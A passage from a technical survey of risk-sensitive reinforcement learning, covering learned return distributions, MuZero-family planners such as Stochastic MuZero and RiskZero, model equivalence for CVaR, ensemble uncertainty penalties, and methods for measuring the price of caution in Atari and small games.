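All of this assumes that the learned distributions are accurate. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) tested that assumption for QR-DQN, IQN and C51, an older program that stores probabilities on a fixed grid of returns. The agents learned small versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, and the paper also tested pretrained QR-DQN agents on the full Atari versions of Breakout and Seaquest. It compared the learned distributions with 9.6 million simulated continuations from 2,450 positions.

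The audit ranked positions by the size of the risk trade-off that the agent's distributions implied. In the top 2%, the continuations refuted between 66% and 84% of these trade-offs at 95% confidence. The agent's strongest predictions matched their positions about as accurately as they did after being randomly reassigned to other positions. A cautious rule is most likely to change the move in these top-ranked positions, so an agent may often give up points there to avoid a risk that does not exist. An agent that plays well on average can still have this problem, because its distributions can have accurate means but inaccurate tails.

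### Searching in a learned model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing program that searches a tree without being given the rules. MuZero predicts only what it needs for planning. One network turns the screen or board into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and an action and produces a reward and the next internal state. A third estimates the value of a state and which moves are promising. Training does not require the internal states to reproduce the screen.

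The original model produces a single next state for each action, which can mislead the search in a game with chance. Suppose a player can take a sure 6 points or draw a card that is equally likely to be red or black. After seeing the card, the player can pass for 0 points or make a call, which wins 10 on red and loses 10 on black. A competent player calls on red and passes on black, so drawing is worth 5 points on average, less than the sure 6.

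In the records of such a player, every call follows a red card. A model given only the actions, not the card, learns that "draw, then call" is worth 10. A search in this model chooses drawing over the sure 6, and a cautious rule has no bad outcome to penalise. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this bias but reports that MuZero still performed surprisingly well in random environments. The search's running average still includes the correct estimate for "draw" alone, whose weight becomes small only after many simulations. The learned move suggestions can also steer the search away from the misleading branch.

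#### Stochastic MuZero

Antonoglou et al. removed the bias by splitting each move into two steps. The player's action first leads to an *afterstate*, the position before the chance event. In 2048, this is the board after the tiles slide and before the new tile appears. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state.

The program has to learn the possible outcomes. During training, an encoder network takes the next observation and assigns it one code from a fixed list. Another network learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate. The search has no future observation to encode, so the program samples a code from the predicted probabilities. It chooses among its own actions as MuZero does.

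The learned distribution collapsed to a single outcome in Go and settled on 21 outcomes in backgammon, one for each distinct dice roll. The program outplayed GNU Backgammon's Grandmaster setting, which examines several million positions per move, while using a much smaller search. At 2048 it averaged about 510,000 points, according to *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022). Ozair's *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* used similar learned codes to treat a chess opponent's replies as chance events, and this planner clearly beat a version of MuZero trained on recorded games.

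Stochastic MuZero maximises the mean return. Its search tree contains separate chance outcomes, so a programmer could compute CVaR from the sampled returns. But each simulation ends with a learned estimate of the mean return from the last position it reaches, so the CVaR would leave out any risk after that position.

### Why a model can be right on average and wrong about risk

Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show that the problem extends beyond the last position in a search to the learned model itself. A model is *proper value equivalent* if it gives every policy the same expected return as the real game. This is enough for a risk-neutral planner, because the best policy in the model is also the best in the game.

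Suppose that "bank" in the dice game is now worth 4 points, while "roll" is still worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. A model that replaces "roll" with a sure 5 is proper value equivalent. Because this model contains no risk, a planner that maximises CVaR at τ = 0.5 correctly calculates the CVaR of "roll" in the model as 5 and chooses it over "bank". In the real game, the CVaR of "roll" is 0, so "bank" is the better choice under the same risk measure.

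Kastner and colleagues prove that value equivalence guarantees good planning only for objectives that depend on the mean alone. They also prove that the possible loss grows as the objective becomes more risk-averse. For example, suppose an agent that maximizes CVaR must choose between a sure 90 points and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The means are equal, so the model cannot distinguish the options. At τ = 0.1, the sure option has a CVaR of 90 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so choosing the gamble loses 90 points of CVaR. For any τ and a top prize of R, a similar pair of options gives a loss of (1 − τ)R.

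A model that reproduces the full return distribution of every policy would support any risk measure, but learning such a model is impractical. Kastner and colleagues instead let the designer choose which statistics of the return the model must match. Planning with the model is then reliable for any risk measure that is a weighted sum of those statistics. Matching the mean and the mean square also supports a variance penalty, because they determine the variance.

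The mean and variance of a return distribution do not determine its CVaR. The earlier free ticket, a 1% chance of 100 points, has the same mean and variance as a gamble that wins 2 points with probability 0.99 and loses 98 otherwise. At τ = 0.01, the CVaR is 0 for the ticket and −98 for the gamble. A model that matches only the mean and variance could therefore represent the harmless ticket as a gamble with a rare, large loss.

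#### Tests of the better-matched models

Kastner and colleagues planned for CVaR at τ = 0.5 in three small games, using models matched on two moments of the return distribution. In all three games, the resulting policies did better than policies from value-equivalent models, across 20 learned models per game. The proofs do not guarantee this improvement, but a tail level of 0.5 is mild enough for two moments to capture much of what matters for CVaR.

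In a simulated option-trading task, researchers added a learned model to an agent based on QR-DQN and allowed it only 10,000 steps of real experience. The better-matched model improved the agent's CVaR at every tail level below about 0.8, while a value-equivalent model helped little at low levels. The better-matched model's advantage over a conventional model, which is trained to predict every feature of the next state, grew as the researchers added irrelevant features.

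The training rule for this larger task can reward a model for removing chance. It penalises the squared difference between the return statistics of one real next state and one from the model. Suppose the statistics are quantiles and the next state is equally likely to be worth a sure 0 or a sure 10. A faithful model draws its own next state at random, so the two states differ half the time and the average squared difference is 50. If a model always predicts a state worth a sure 5, the squared difference is only 25. The problem is smaller with raw moments, because the moments of a mixture are the averages of its parts' moments.

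### RiskZero

*RiskZero* (Yassin and Wen, ICML 2026) makes MuZero risk-averse. Yassin and Wen call it the first MuZero-family method for risk-sensitive decisions. *RobustZero*, also related to MuZero, guards against disturbed observations, such as those from noisy sensors, rather than bad luck in the game.

RiskZero learns three distributions: the return collected before the current position, the immediate reward of each action, and the return still to come. The one for past return is new to the MuZero family and serves the same purpose as in Zhou and colleagues' method. The network estimates it from past observations and actions. Each simulation then works as follows:

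1. The program draws D samples of the past return at the current position.
2. It walks down the tree and draws D samples of the reward for every action on the path.
3. At a new position, it draws D samples of the remaining return.
4. It adds the samples up, with discounting, to get D possible returns for the whole game.
5. It sorts these totals and averages them with the weights of the chosen risk measure.
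6. It passes the result back up the path to update the ratings of the actions there.

In Zhou and colleagues' game with D = 10 and τ = 0.1, a program that gambled on its first decision typically draws nine past returns of 100 and one of −10 at its second. Adding the sure −5 gives nine totals of 95 and one of −15, for a CVaR of −15. Adding a second gamble typically gives eight totals of 200 and two of 90, for an estimated CVaR of 90, so the program correctly gambles. The estimate is above the true CVaR of 79 because a double loss has a 1% chance and so is absent from about nine in ten sets of ten samples.

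*RiskZero* reports better results than leading risk-sensitive programs, with less training experience, in both visual tasks that test caution and larger combinatorial problems. Gumbel search, which draws candidate moves at random from the learned policy, beat the usual MuZero search and needed fewer samples of the return. Yassin and Wen also prove that the method converges to the best cautious policy within the class they consider, provided that every history keeps occurring in training.

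#### Deterministic dynamics and stationary policies

Yassin and Wen limit the method in two ways that matter for games with dice. It applies only to games with deterministic dynamics, where an action always leads to the same next state and only the reward can vary, and only to *stationary* policies, which apply the same rule at every step.

With deterministic dynamics, the positions depend only on the player's actions, so they contain no information about the player's luck. The past return stays uncertain, and each decision takes the whole game into account. In a dice game, the positions reveal the rolls. Once the player knows that the first gamble lost, adding the past return no longer changes the ranking of the options, and the rule again picks the sure −5. A score counter on the screen would have the same effect, because the next observation would depend on the random reward.

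A stationary policy that ignores the score can also fall short of the best static CVaR, as in the earlier game with an optional second round.

| Program | Next state after an action | Reward and later return | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | One | Means | Highest mean |
| Stochastic MuZero | Several, with learned probabilities | Means | Highest mean |
| RiskZero | One | Distributions | Lowest risk over the whole game, among stationary policies |

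To play 2048 or backgammon cautiously, an agent would need to model several possible next states, as Stochastic MuZero does, and predict return distributions, as RiskZero does. It would also need a record of the score, such as the stock. Yassin and Wen suggest this combination as a next step.

### Penalising disagreement between models

A common way to measure an agent's ignorance is to train several networks on the same task, from different starting points or on different samples of the data. Where data are plentiful, this *ensemble* tends to agree. Where data are scarce, its predictions differ. Subtracting the spread of the predictions from their mean looks just like a penalty on standard deviation, but it penalises model uncertainty and not outcome randomness. With G for the return and m for a randomly chosen member of the ensemble, the total variance splits into the two parts:

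$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid m)\big]}_{\text{outcome randomness}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid m]\big)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Suppose an agent has three options. It knows from long experience that the first is a coin flip between 10 and 0 and that the second always gives 4.5. It has rarely tried the third, a door that in fact always gives 6. Five models predict fixed payoffs of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for the door. The table shows the mean minus one standard deviation of each kind.

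| Option | Mean | Penalty on outcomes | Penalty on disagreement | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, 10 or 0 | 5 | 0 | **5** | 0 |
| Safe option, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | **4.5** |
| Unfamiliar door | 6 | **6** | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Each penalty leads the agent to a different option. If a designer wants steady scores but penalises disagreement between the models, the agent takes the coin flip, the only option of the three with a random payoff. The mistake could go unnoticed in early tests, because the agent avoids unfamiliar doors and so appears cautious. As data accumulate, the models converge, the penalty vanishes, and the agent becomes risk-neutral. A designer who worries about errors in the model can just as easily make the reverse mistake of penalising only outcome randomness. That agent takes the door, and would do so even if the door really paid 2.

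Researchers have used ensembles both to discourage risk and to guide exploration. In 2019, Pan, Seita and colleagues trained a simulated driver with a penalty on the variance among an ensemble's value estimates, against an adversary that sought out the same variance. That year, Miłoś and colleagues added an ensemble to a tree search, mainly to guide exploration. *Deep Exploration by Planning With Uncertainty in Deep Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Oren, 2022) also uses model uncertainty to direct the planner towards unfamiliar parts of the game.

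Whether an agent should get a bonus or a penalty for trying actions it knows little about depends mostly on whether it can still collect data. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, combine such a bonus with a CVaR objective. While learning, their agent shifts probability from the bad end of its estimated return distribution to the good end, so it tries unfamiliar actions and finds out which ones are safe. In several simulated tasks, it learned good CVaR policies substantially faster than the alternatives. *One Risk To Rule Them All* deals with agents that learn from a fixed set of records and cannot explore. It penalises model uncertainty to keep the agent close to situations the records cover, and outcome randomness to steer it away from dangerous gambles.

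#### Learning during the game

In a *Bayes-adaptive* problem, the state includes the agent's current beliefs about the rules, so a plan can account for what the agent will learn as it plays. In 2021, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes applied CVaR to the total return in such problems, which makes the agent averse to both uncertainty about the rules and chance within the game.

Suppose a coin pays +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the player must take ten flips. With a fair coin, wins and losses partly cancel, and the CVaR at τ = 0.25 is about −3.9. Suppose instead that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The chance of winning the first flip is still 50%, but the total is either +10 or −10, and the CVaR is −10. A planner that treats the flips as independent would still estimate about −3.9, badly underestimating the risk.

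If the player may stop at any time, one flip reveals which coin it is. A player who stops after a loss ends with +10 or −1, for a mean of 4.5. A CVaR planner that accounts for the option to stop prefers playing to not playing at any τ above 0.55. A planner whose model includes the fixed coin but requires all ten flips refuses the game at every τ below 1.

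## Setting the level of caution and measuring its effect

No formula gives the right τ, λ or β for a new game, because a designer rarely knows the game's disasters beforehand and an agent's errors can stop it from achieving its objective. The practical approach is to try several settings and measure how much each lowers the average score and how it changes the scores in the worst games.

### A test procedure

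1. Fix the game's randomness. Choose one version of the game and a list of random seeds that the agent never trains on, and have every policy play the whole list. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, start evaluation game i from seed 1000 + i. Two policies then begin from the same layout, which removes some luck from the comparison, although their games may diverge once they act differently.
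2. Train or plan at several levels of caution, such as τ = 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, with the same budget for each. For a learning agent, this means equal training steps and several training runs per level. For tree search, Trinh and colleagues give every planner the same starting state, depth, number of simulations and method of playing out positions.
3. Freeze each policy and switch off exploration. In the Atari game Phoenix, the agent of Clark and colleagues scored 330,000 with no random actions, 194,000 when 1% of its actions were random and 94,000 at 3%.
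4. Play several hundred games or more with each policy, and compute the mean and the CVaR from those games. Use one tail level for all policies, whatever τ they trained with. The planner's own estimates are no substitute, because a search that picks the action with the highest estimated CVaR tends to pick an overestimate.
5. Plot each setting as a point, with mean score on the vertical axis and CVaR on the horizontal.
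6. Choose a setting, then test it again on new games.

### Reading the plot

Suppose four settings give these results:

| τ used by the planner | Mean score | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 96 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 90 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 48 |

Better settings lie higher and further to the right. The vertical drop from the point for τ = 1 shows how much mean score is lost to risk aversion. Lowering τ to 0.5 reduces the mean by 4 points and raises CVaR by 25, which is a small loss for the gain. Lowering it further to 0.25 reduces the mean by another 6 points and raises CVaR by only 7.

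One setting *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both mean score and CVaR and better on one of them. Here τ = 0.25 dominates τ = 0.1, which has a mean 20 points lower and a worse CVaR, so even a very cautious user has no reason to pick τ = 0.1. The choice among the other three settings depends on how the user weights the two measures. Someone who gives the mean 80% of the weight and CVaR 20% would choose τ = 0.5, while someone who weights them equally would narrowly prefer τ = 0.25.

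Tetteh and Fleming's tests contain many dominated settings. Their simulated robots collect reward under a limit of 25 per game on a separate safety cost, so lower values in the tail are better. On the PointGoal1 navigation task, three standard algorithms had returns of about 25.5, and their worst tenth of games had an average cost between 110 and 134. A fourth, CPO, would have looked like the safe choice on mean cost alone, which was 19 and within the limit. But its return was only 2.9, and the average cost in its worst tenth of games was 139.

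Tetteh and Fleming then tightened the safety constraint in four different ways. Returns fell towards zero, while the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 settings they plotted brought the tail cost within the limit. In simulated running tasks, however, several methods did so and still earned high returns.

Their explanation is that a method can control the tail only if it can often produce games that are both safe and high-scoring. One of their agents was safe in every evaluation game of a running task, but only 7% of its games in a navigation task were both safe and high-scoring. This is plausible, but all the successes were in running tasks and all the failures in navigation, so another difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

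It is also easy to read too much into a finding that no rival dominates a method, because the method with the highest mean return can't be dominated, however bad its tail is. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, compared seven methods on five tasks, with five training runs each. No rival had both a higher mean return and a lower tail cost than their method on any task. Their result is stronger on one task, Push1, where their method at least matched every rival on both measures.

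### What to record

| Quantity | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Mean score | The price of risk aversion |
| CVaR at a fixed tail level | Whether the worst games improved |
| Spread between games | How much one trained policy's score varies |
| Spread between training runs | How much the result depends on luck in training |
| Disaster rate | How often the event the user fears happens |
| Game length | Stalling, or early failure |
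| How often the agent takes the safe option | Whether it became cautious or just plays worse |

The spread between policies and the spread across one policy's games need separate columns. Suppose one method produces two policies, one that always scores 50 and one that always scores 150. Another method produces two policies that each score 50 or 150 with equal probability. If a researcher pools the games, the two methods look identical. But a user of the first method can keep the policy that scores 150 and face no risk, while either policy from the second method will still score 50 half the time.

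CVaR has to be computed within each training run before averaging across runs. Even that average can hide a bad run. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's running tasks, an algorithm's tail cost averaged 18 over three runs, below the limit of 25, but at least one run exceeded the limit. They count a method as safe only if every run meets the limit.

Researchers should define what counts as a disaster before testing starts. Trinh and colleagues count bankruptcies, falls from a cliff and similar events, depending on the game. This count is easy to understand, but it leaves out how badly the agent did in other poor games.

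An agent's behaviour can show how cautious it is even when that isn't clear from its score statistics. In *Beyond Expectation* (2026), agents crossed a grid beside a cliff. The risk-averse agent stayed farthest from the edge, and the risk-seeking one walked along it. The risk-seeking agent's games all lasted exactly 15 steps, so low spread does not prove that an agent is cautious. Two agents trained to maximise CVaR finished in fewer steps on average, so short games are not proof of boldness either.

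### How many games are enough

With 200 games and τ = 0.05, the CVaR is estimated from only the 10 lowest-scoring games. A disaster with a 1% chance per game has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of never appearing in those 200 games. If none appears, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

Suppose a policy scores 0 in the 1% of games where a disaster happens and 100 in the rest. Its true CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 80. In a test of 200 games, the estimate is the average of the 10 lowest scores, so each disaster lowers it by 10 points. The estimate would be 100 in about 13% of such tests and 60 or less in about 14%.

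| Games | Games in the tail | Chance of seeing no disaster | Standard error of CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 37% | 20 |
| 200 | 10 | 13% | 14 |
| 500 | 25 | 0.7% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.004% | 6 |

The mean is much easier to measure. Its standard error after 200 games is only 0.7 points, one twentieth of the error in CVaR. The factor of 20 is 1/τ, and it follows from a result that Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove. If a policy falls short of the highest possible score less often than τ, then

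$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau = \frac{\text{mean} - (1-\tau)\times\text{highest score}}{\tau}.$$

In the example, this gives (99 − 95)/0.05 = 80. CVaR and the mean always rank policies in this range the same way, so there is no trade-off to plot. A tail level below the disaster rate would make the rankings differ, but it would require many more games.

Comparing disaster rates also takes large samples. A researcher needs about 2,300 games per policy to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level.

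Testing many settings and picking the best adds another error, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. If five settings all had a true CVaR of 80 and the agent played a separate 200 games at each, the highest of the five estimates would average about 94. The final test on new games removes this bias.

If the simulator can restart from any position, an evaluator can estimate the CVaR more precisely with the same number of samples by concentrating them on the moves that affect it most. Bourigault and colleagues first sample every state and action equally, then estimate how strongly the uncertainty about each one affects the CVaR. They divide the remaining samples in proportion to that influence. For example, two moves with influences of 1 and 3 get a quarter and three quarters of the samples, and the variance of the estimate is 20% lower than with an equal split.

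In their cliff-walking test, this method reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with playing whole games for the same number of steps. But if the first round misses a rare disaster, the method may hardly sample the move that causes it. In a test where all moves mattered equally, its error was more than four times that of equal sampling. A safer version bases half of its allocation on how often the policy visits each position. Both versions need a small set of states, so they can't be applied directly to Atari.

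### Traps in Atari tests

Atari results depend on settings unrelated to the risk measure, such as sticky actions, and all the agents in a comparison need the same sticky-action setting. Clark and colleagues use sticky actions by default. They also tested a five-game subset without them, but with a single training run, and they advise caution about that result.

Telling the agent when it loses a life has a large effect. The program marks the lost life as an ending in the agent's training data, although the game continues. The learning target for that step then contains no future reward, so the agent learns that losing any life costs it everything still to come. This makes even a risk-neutral agent guard its lives. Clark and colleagues trained the same algorithm with and without this signal:

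| Game | Without life information | With life information |
|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 168,340 | 445,827 |
| Double Dunk | 23 | 23 |
| Name This Game | 27,917 | 28,834 |
| Phoenix | 427,481 | 589,662 |
| Q\*bert | 42,927 | 130,348 |

They conclude that results with and without life information are not comparable. If only the cautious agent received this information, a researcher could easily mistake gains from the information for gains from the risk measure.

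Clark and colleagues also clip rewards during training, as DQN does. A researcher testing a cautious agent trained with clipped rewards should compute CVaR for both the clipped, discounted return used in training and the actual score. If CVaR improves only for the training return, the agent learned its objective, but that objective was the wrong one for improving the CVaR of the score.

Averaging over games is also a problem, because some games have much larger scores than others. Researchers usually rescale each game so that random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. On this scale, the agent of Clark and colleagues has a mean of 21.6 over 60 games, a median of 4.7 and an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half) of 7.4. In Chopper Command it scored 956,870, compared with 7,387 for a human, which is about 145 after rescaling. That one game adds 2.4 to the mean. The loss in score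 from risk aversion, averaged over 60 games, could likewise come mostly from one or two of them, so it is better to report each game separately. Pooling raw scores from different games before computing CVaR is even worse, because the tail would mostly contain games with small scores.

Reporting an agent's best evaluation can also overstate its performance. Clark and colleagues evaluate their agent on 100 games after every million frames and, as is standard, report the best evaluation for each game. Over 200 million frames, this picks the highest of about 200 noisy results. With CVaR at τ = 0.05, each result would be based on only five of the 100 games, so the best one could be far too optimistic.

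### Adjusting caution during play

A fixed τ may be too cautious in one part of a game and too bold in another. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent set τ at every step according to how unfamiliar the current state is. The method uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its output in the states the agent visits. The second network's error u is therefore larger in unfamiliar states. After dividing u by its running average, the agent uses

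$$\tau = e^{-u}.$$

A state of average familiarity gets τ = 0.37. This value falls to 0.05 when the error is three times the average and rises to 0.90 when the error is a tenth of the average.

Schubert and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots. On difficult terrain, the adaptive agent scored about as well as the others and eventually fell a quarter as often as a risk-neutral agent and a seventh as often as agents with a fixed τ. In some training runs on another task, the agent stayed too cautious to explore and did much worse.

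Their argument that no fixed τ works everywhere has weaker support. In a grid world with lava and wind, the best τ was 0.5 when the usual wind grew stronger, and 0.1 or 0.9 when the wind changed direction. But they tested each setting in only 100 games. The widest gap in failure rates was between 34% and 49%, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about that size between the best and worst of about ten identical settings, each tested in 100 independent games.

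The method responds to model uncertainty, not to chance in the game. In a dice game, it gives a familiar position a τ close to 1 even if the next roll could end the game. *DRL-ORA* (2023), a later method, also adjusts caution to the agent's uncertainty about its environment, and it outperformed fixed levels and earlier adaptive methods in its paper's tests. Trinh and colleagues leave adaptive levels for their tree searches to future work.

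An adaptive agent should appear on the same plot as the fixed settings, with CVaR measured at the same tail level. Adapting is worth the added complexity only if some user would prefer the adaptive agent's point on the plot to that of every fixed setting. Logging τ at each step makes it possible to check whether the agent was cautious in dangerous positions or only in unfamiliar ones.

### A cautious-looking rule with a worse tail

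Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, compared learned caution with a hand-set rule. In their task, an underwater robot collects data at some points on a grid and delivers it at others. The penalty for moving grows with the amount of data the robot carries, and in some tests each step may destroy the robot.

The learned agents choose between going to the nearest collection point and going to the nearest delivery point. During training, the cautious agent samples two possible next states at each step and learns from the worse one, which amounts to a nested Gini penalty with λ = 1. The risk-neutral agent samples one. The hand-set rule sends a loaded robot to deliver when

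$$\text{distance to collection} \ge \gamma \times \frac{\text{distance to delivery}}{\text{data carried}},$$

where γ is a threshold (not the discount factor) set to 2,000. Patel and Ruszczyński describe this rule as highly conservative. They tested all three on the same 300 layouts and measured the *semideviation*, the average shortfall below a policy's own mean, with games above the mean counting as zero.

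| Chance of destruction per step | Measure | Risk-neutral | Cautious | Hand-set rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean | 229 | 220 | 62 |
| None | Semideviation | 742 | 719 | 805 |
| 5% | Mean | 127 | 129 | −67 |
| 5% | Semideviation | 211 | 186 | 212 |
| 10% | Mean | 38 | 52 | −98 |
| 10% | Semideviation | 122 | 112 | 119 |

The cautious agent dominates the hand-set rule in all three conditions. At a 10% chance of destruction, the rule has a slightly smaller semideviation than the risk-neutral agent, but semideviation is measured from each agent's own mean, and the rule's mean is 136 points lower. The mean minus the semideviation is −84 for the risk-neutral agent, −60 for the cautious one and −217 for the rule.

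The formula may explain why the rule does so badly. A larger γ makes the robot less willing to deliver, so it carries its data for longer. Patel and Ruszczyński attribute the worst results to long trips with a full load, and they find that the cautious agent delivers earlier.

The comparison between the two learned agents is much less certain. A standard deviation is always at least twice the semideviation, so with no destruction the standard error of the risk-neutral mean is at least 86 points, while the agents' means differ by only 9. At a 10% chance of destruction, the standard error is at least 14 points, about the same as the cautious agent's apparent gain. Using the same layouts for both agents should make the comparison more precise, but the paper doesn't report error bars or the differences for each layout. When destruction is possible, the rule scores between 136 and 194 points less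 than the risk-neutral agent, a gap too large for this kind of noise to explain.

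## Changed play and lost points in small games

In a small game, a program can often find the best plan for each objective, or come very close. Any difference in average score between a cautious planner and a risk-neutral one then comes from the objective, not from mistakes in search or learning.

### Why an exact cautious planner never gains on average

Suppose both planners choose from the same set of policies Π and play for the same score G. Let π₀ be the risk-neutral planner's choice and π₁ the cautious planner's. Then

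$$\mathbb{E}[G(\pi_0)] = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[G(\pi_1)],$$

because π₁ is one of the policies in Π. The price of risk aversion is the left side minus the right side, so it is never negative.

Risk aversion doesn't lower the average score when the cautious policy also has the highest mean. This happens in a game without chance, where each policy's score is fixed. It also happens when the safe option ties for the best mean, as with a sure 5 against a coin flip for 10 or 0, or when one policy has both the highest mean and the best tail.

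Unlike a risk-neutral planner, a cautious one may need to keep track of its score so far. This difference does not weaken the result, because remembering past rewards cannot raise the best achievable average score if the player can see the whole state and the number of steps left.

For objectives of the form "mean minus λ times a risk penalty", more caution never raises the mean either. Let the best policy at λ₁ have mean m₁ and risk R₁, and let the best policy at a higher setting λ₂ have mean m₂ and risk R₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own setting:

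$$m_1 - \lambda_1 R_1 \ge m_2 - \lambda_1 R_2, \qquad m_2 - \lambda_2 R_2 \ge m_1 - \lambda_2 R_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives R₁ ≥ R₂, and the left one then gives m₁ ≥ m₂. Lowering τ in CVaR, however, can raise the mean, because a plan that is best for the worst tenth of games can have a higher mean than the plan that is best for the worst half.

If a cautious agent has a higher true mean than a risk-neutral one, at least one of the assumptions is false. The risk-neutral agent may not have found its best policy, the two agents may have had different policies to choose from, or the researcher may have judged them on a different score from the one they planned for.

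### A game of ten bets

Rigter and colleagues measured the mean and the tail on four tasks, with 20,000 games for every plan. One task is a betting game adapted from Bäuerle and Ott. The player starts with 5 units of money and can stake up to 5 units in each of ten rounds. The player wins an amount equal to the stake with probability 0.7, wins a jackpot of ten times the stake with probability 0.05, and otherwise loses the stake. The player's money cannot exceed 100. The paper records a cost of 100 minus the final money, but the figures below show the final money itself.

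The odds heavily favour the player, as each unit staked gains 0.7 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.25 = 0.95 units on average. The risk-neutral plan ends with an average of 41.7, but it averages only 2.6 in its worst fifth of games and loses everything in its worst 2%.

The plan for τ = 0.02 never bets, so it ends every game with its original 5 units and gives up 36.7 in average score. A bet loses a quarter of the time, and ten rounds are too few to recover losses reliably enough to raise the average of the worst 2% of games above 5.

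At τ = 0.2, the standard CVaR plan does bet. It averages 17.1 over all games and 8.0 in the worst fifth. Its overall average is 24.7 units lower than the risk-neutral plan's, and its average in the worst fifth is 5.4 units higher.

### Switching to bold play after a good start

Part of that loss is unnecessary. Once a good start has reduced the adversary's budget to zero, the standard plan guards against the worst possible outcome, which is more caution than is needed to achieve the best CVaR. In the betting game, an agent following this plan usually stops betting after a jackpot.

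Rigter and colleagues' *lexicographic* method ranks plans by CVaR and uses the mean to break ties. For scores, it works like this:

1. Compute the standard CVaR plan.
2. Play that plan many times to estimate the cut-off, which is the score at the upper edge of the worst fraction τ.
3. For each position and action, compute the final score that the player can still guarantee after taking the action, including points already won.
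4. Find the plan with the highest mean that uses only actions whose guaranteed score is at least the cut-off.
5. Begin each game with the standard plan, and switch to the plan from step 4 once the adversary gives the game so far a probability of zero.

After the switch, no game can end below the cut-off, so the bolder play cannot make the tail worse.

In the betting game, step 4 allows any bet that would leave the player at or above the cut-off if it lost. Suppose the cut-off is 12 and a player holds 50 units with seven rounds left. Losing 5 units in every round would still leave 15, so the player can stake the maximum each time. Seven such bets gain about 33 units on average, ignoring the cap of 100, but a player following the standard plan would typically decline them all.

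At τ = 0.2, the method raises the average from 17.1 to 24.4. The worst fifth of games averages 8.1, compared with 8.0 for the standard plan, a difference within sampling error. At τ = 0.02, the method changes nothing because the player never bets, and so never has the lucky win that would trigger the switch.

### The price in four tasks

In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine has 15 steps to reach one of several treasures. Travelling further can bring a more valuable treasure, but the submarine may run out of time. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.6 and drifts to either side with probability 0.2 each. It loses 5 points with every step.

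The inventory task covers ten rounds of buying stock. Each item costs 1 to buy and sells for 3, and holding an unsold item costs 1 per round. Demand changes by up to 5 units from one round to the next. The fourth task is a drive across Los Angeles, with journey times based on road sensor data and occasional severe traffic jams.

The table shows scores, so higher is better. The score for the drive is the negative of the journey time in minutes. "Tail" is the average score over the worst 2% or 20% of games.

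| Task and level | Mean: risk-neutral | Mean: standard CVaR | Mean: lexicographic | Tail: risk-neutral | Tail: standard CVaR | Tail: lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, 2% | 41.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Betting, 20% | 41.7 | 17.1 | 24.4 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Deep Sea Treasure, 2% | 184.9 | 97.3 | 147.9 | −75.0 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| Deep Sea Treasure, 20% | 184.9 | 150.6 | 159.9 | 46.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
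| Inventory, 2% | 164.4 | 113.8 | 149.6 | −16.4 | 13.5 | 13.1 |
| Inventory, 20% | 164.4 | 127.5 | 149.9 | 29.5 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Drive, 2% | −120.2 | −167.4 | −164.1 | −316.0 | −210.2 | −211.2 |
| Drive, 20% | −120.2 | −134.1 | −132.8 | −217.9 | −172.1 | −171.6 |

Average score falls in every row, as the proof requires, and the standard plan loses more at the 2% level than at the 20% level in all four tasks. The improvement in bad outcomes varies widely relative to this loss. At the 20% level, the cautious driver's average trip is 14 minutes longer, but a bad trip is 46 minutes shorter. The cautious gambler loses more than 4 units of mean for every unit gained in the tail.

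In Deep Sea Treasure at 2%, the risk-neutral submarine's tail score of −75 means that it ran out of time in every game in that tail. The standard CVaR plan avoids almost all of this loss but lowers the average score by 88 points. The lexicographic plan has nearly the same tail score and lowers the average by 37. In the inventory task at 2%, the lexicographic plan lowers the average by 15, compared with 51 for the standard plan.

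But on the drive it saves only 3 of the 47 minutes, possibly because a driver who has already taken the slower, more predictable roads has few bold choices left, while a gambler who wins a jackpot early can still use all the remaining rounds.

Risk-averse planning also took more computing time. Planning for the betting game took 35 seconds with the risk-neutral objective and about 1 hour 44 minutes with CVaR. The lexicographic step added 5% to 31% to the CVaR planning time in three tasks and almost 150% in the inventory task.

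The adversary method can overestimate a plan's CVaR, so these plans may not have the best possible tails. This does not affect the comparison of lost points, because all the figures in the table come from played games.

### Cautious tree search on five tasks

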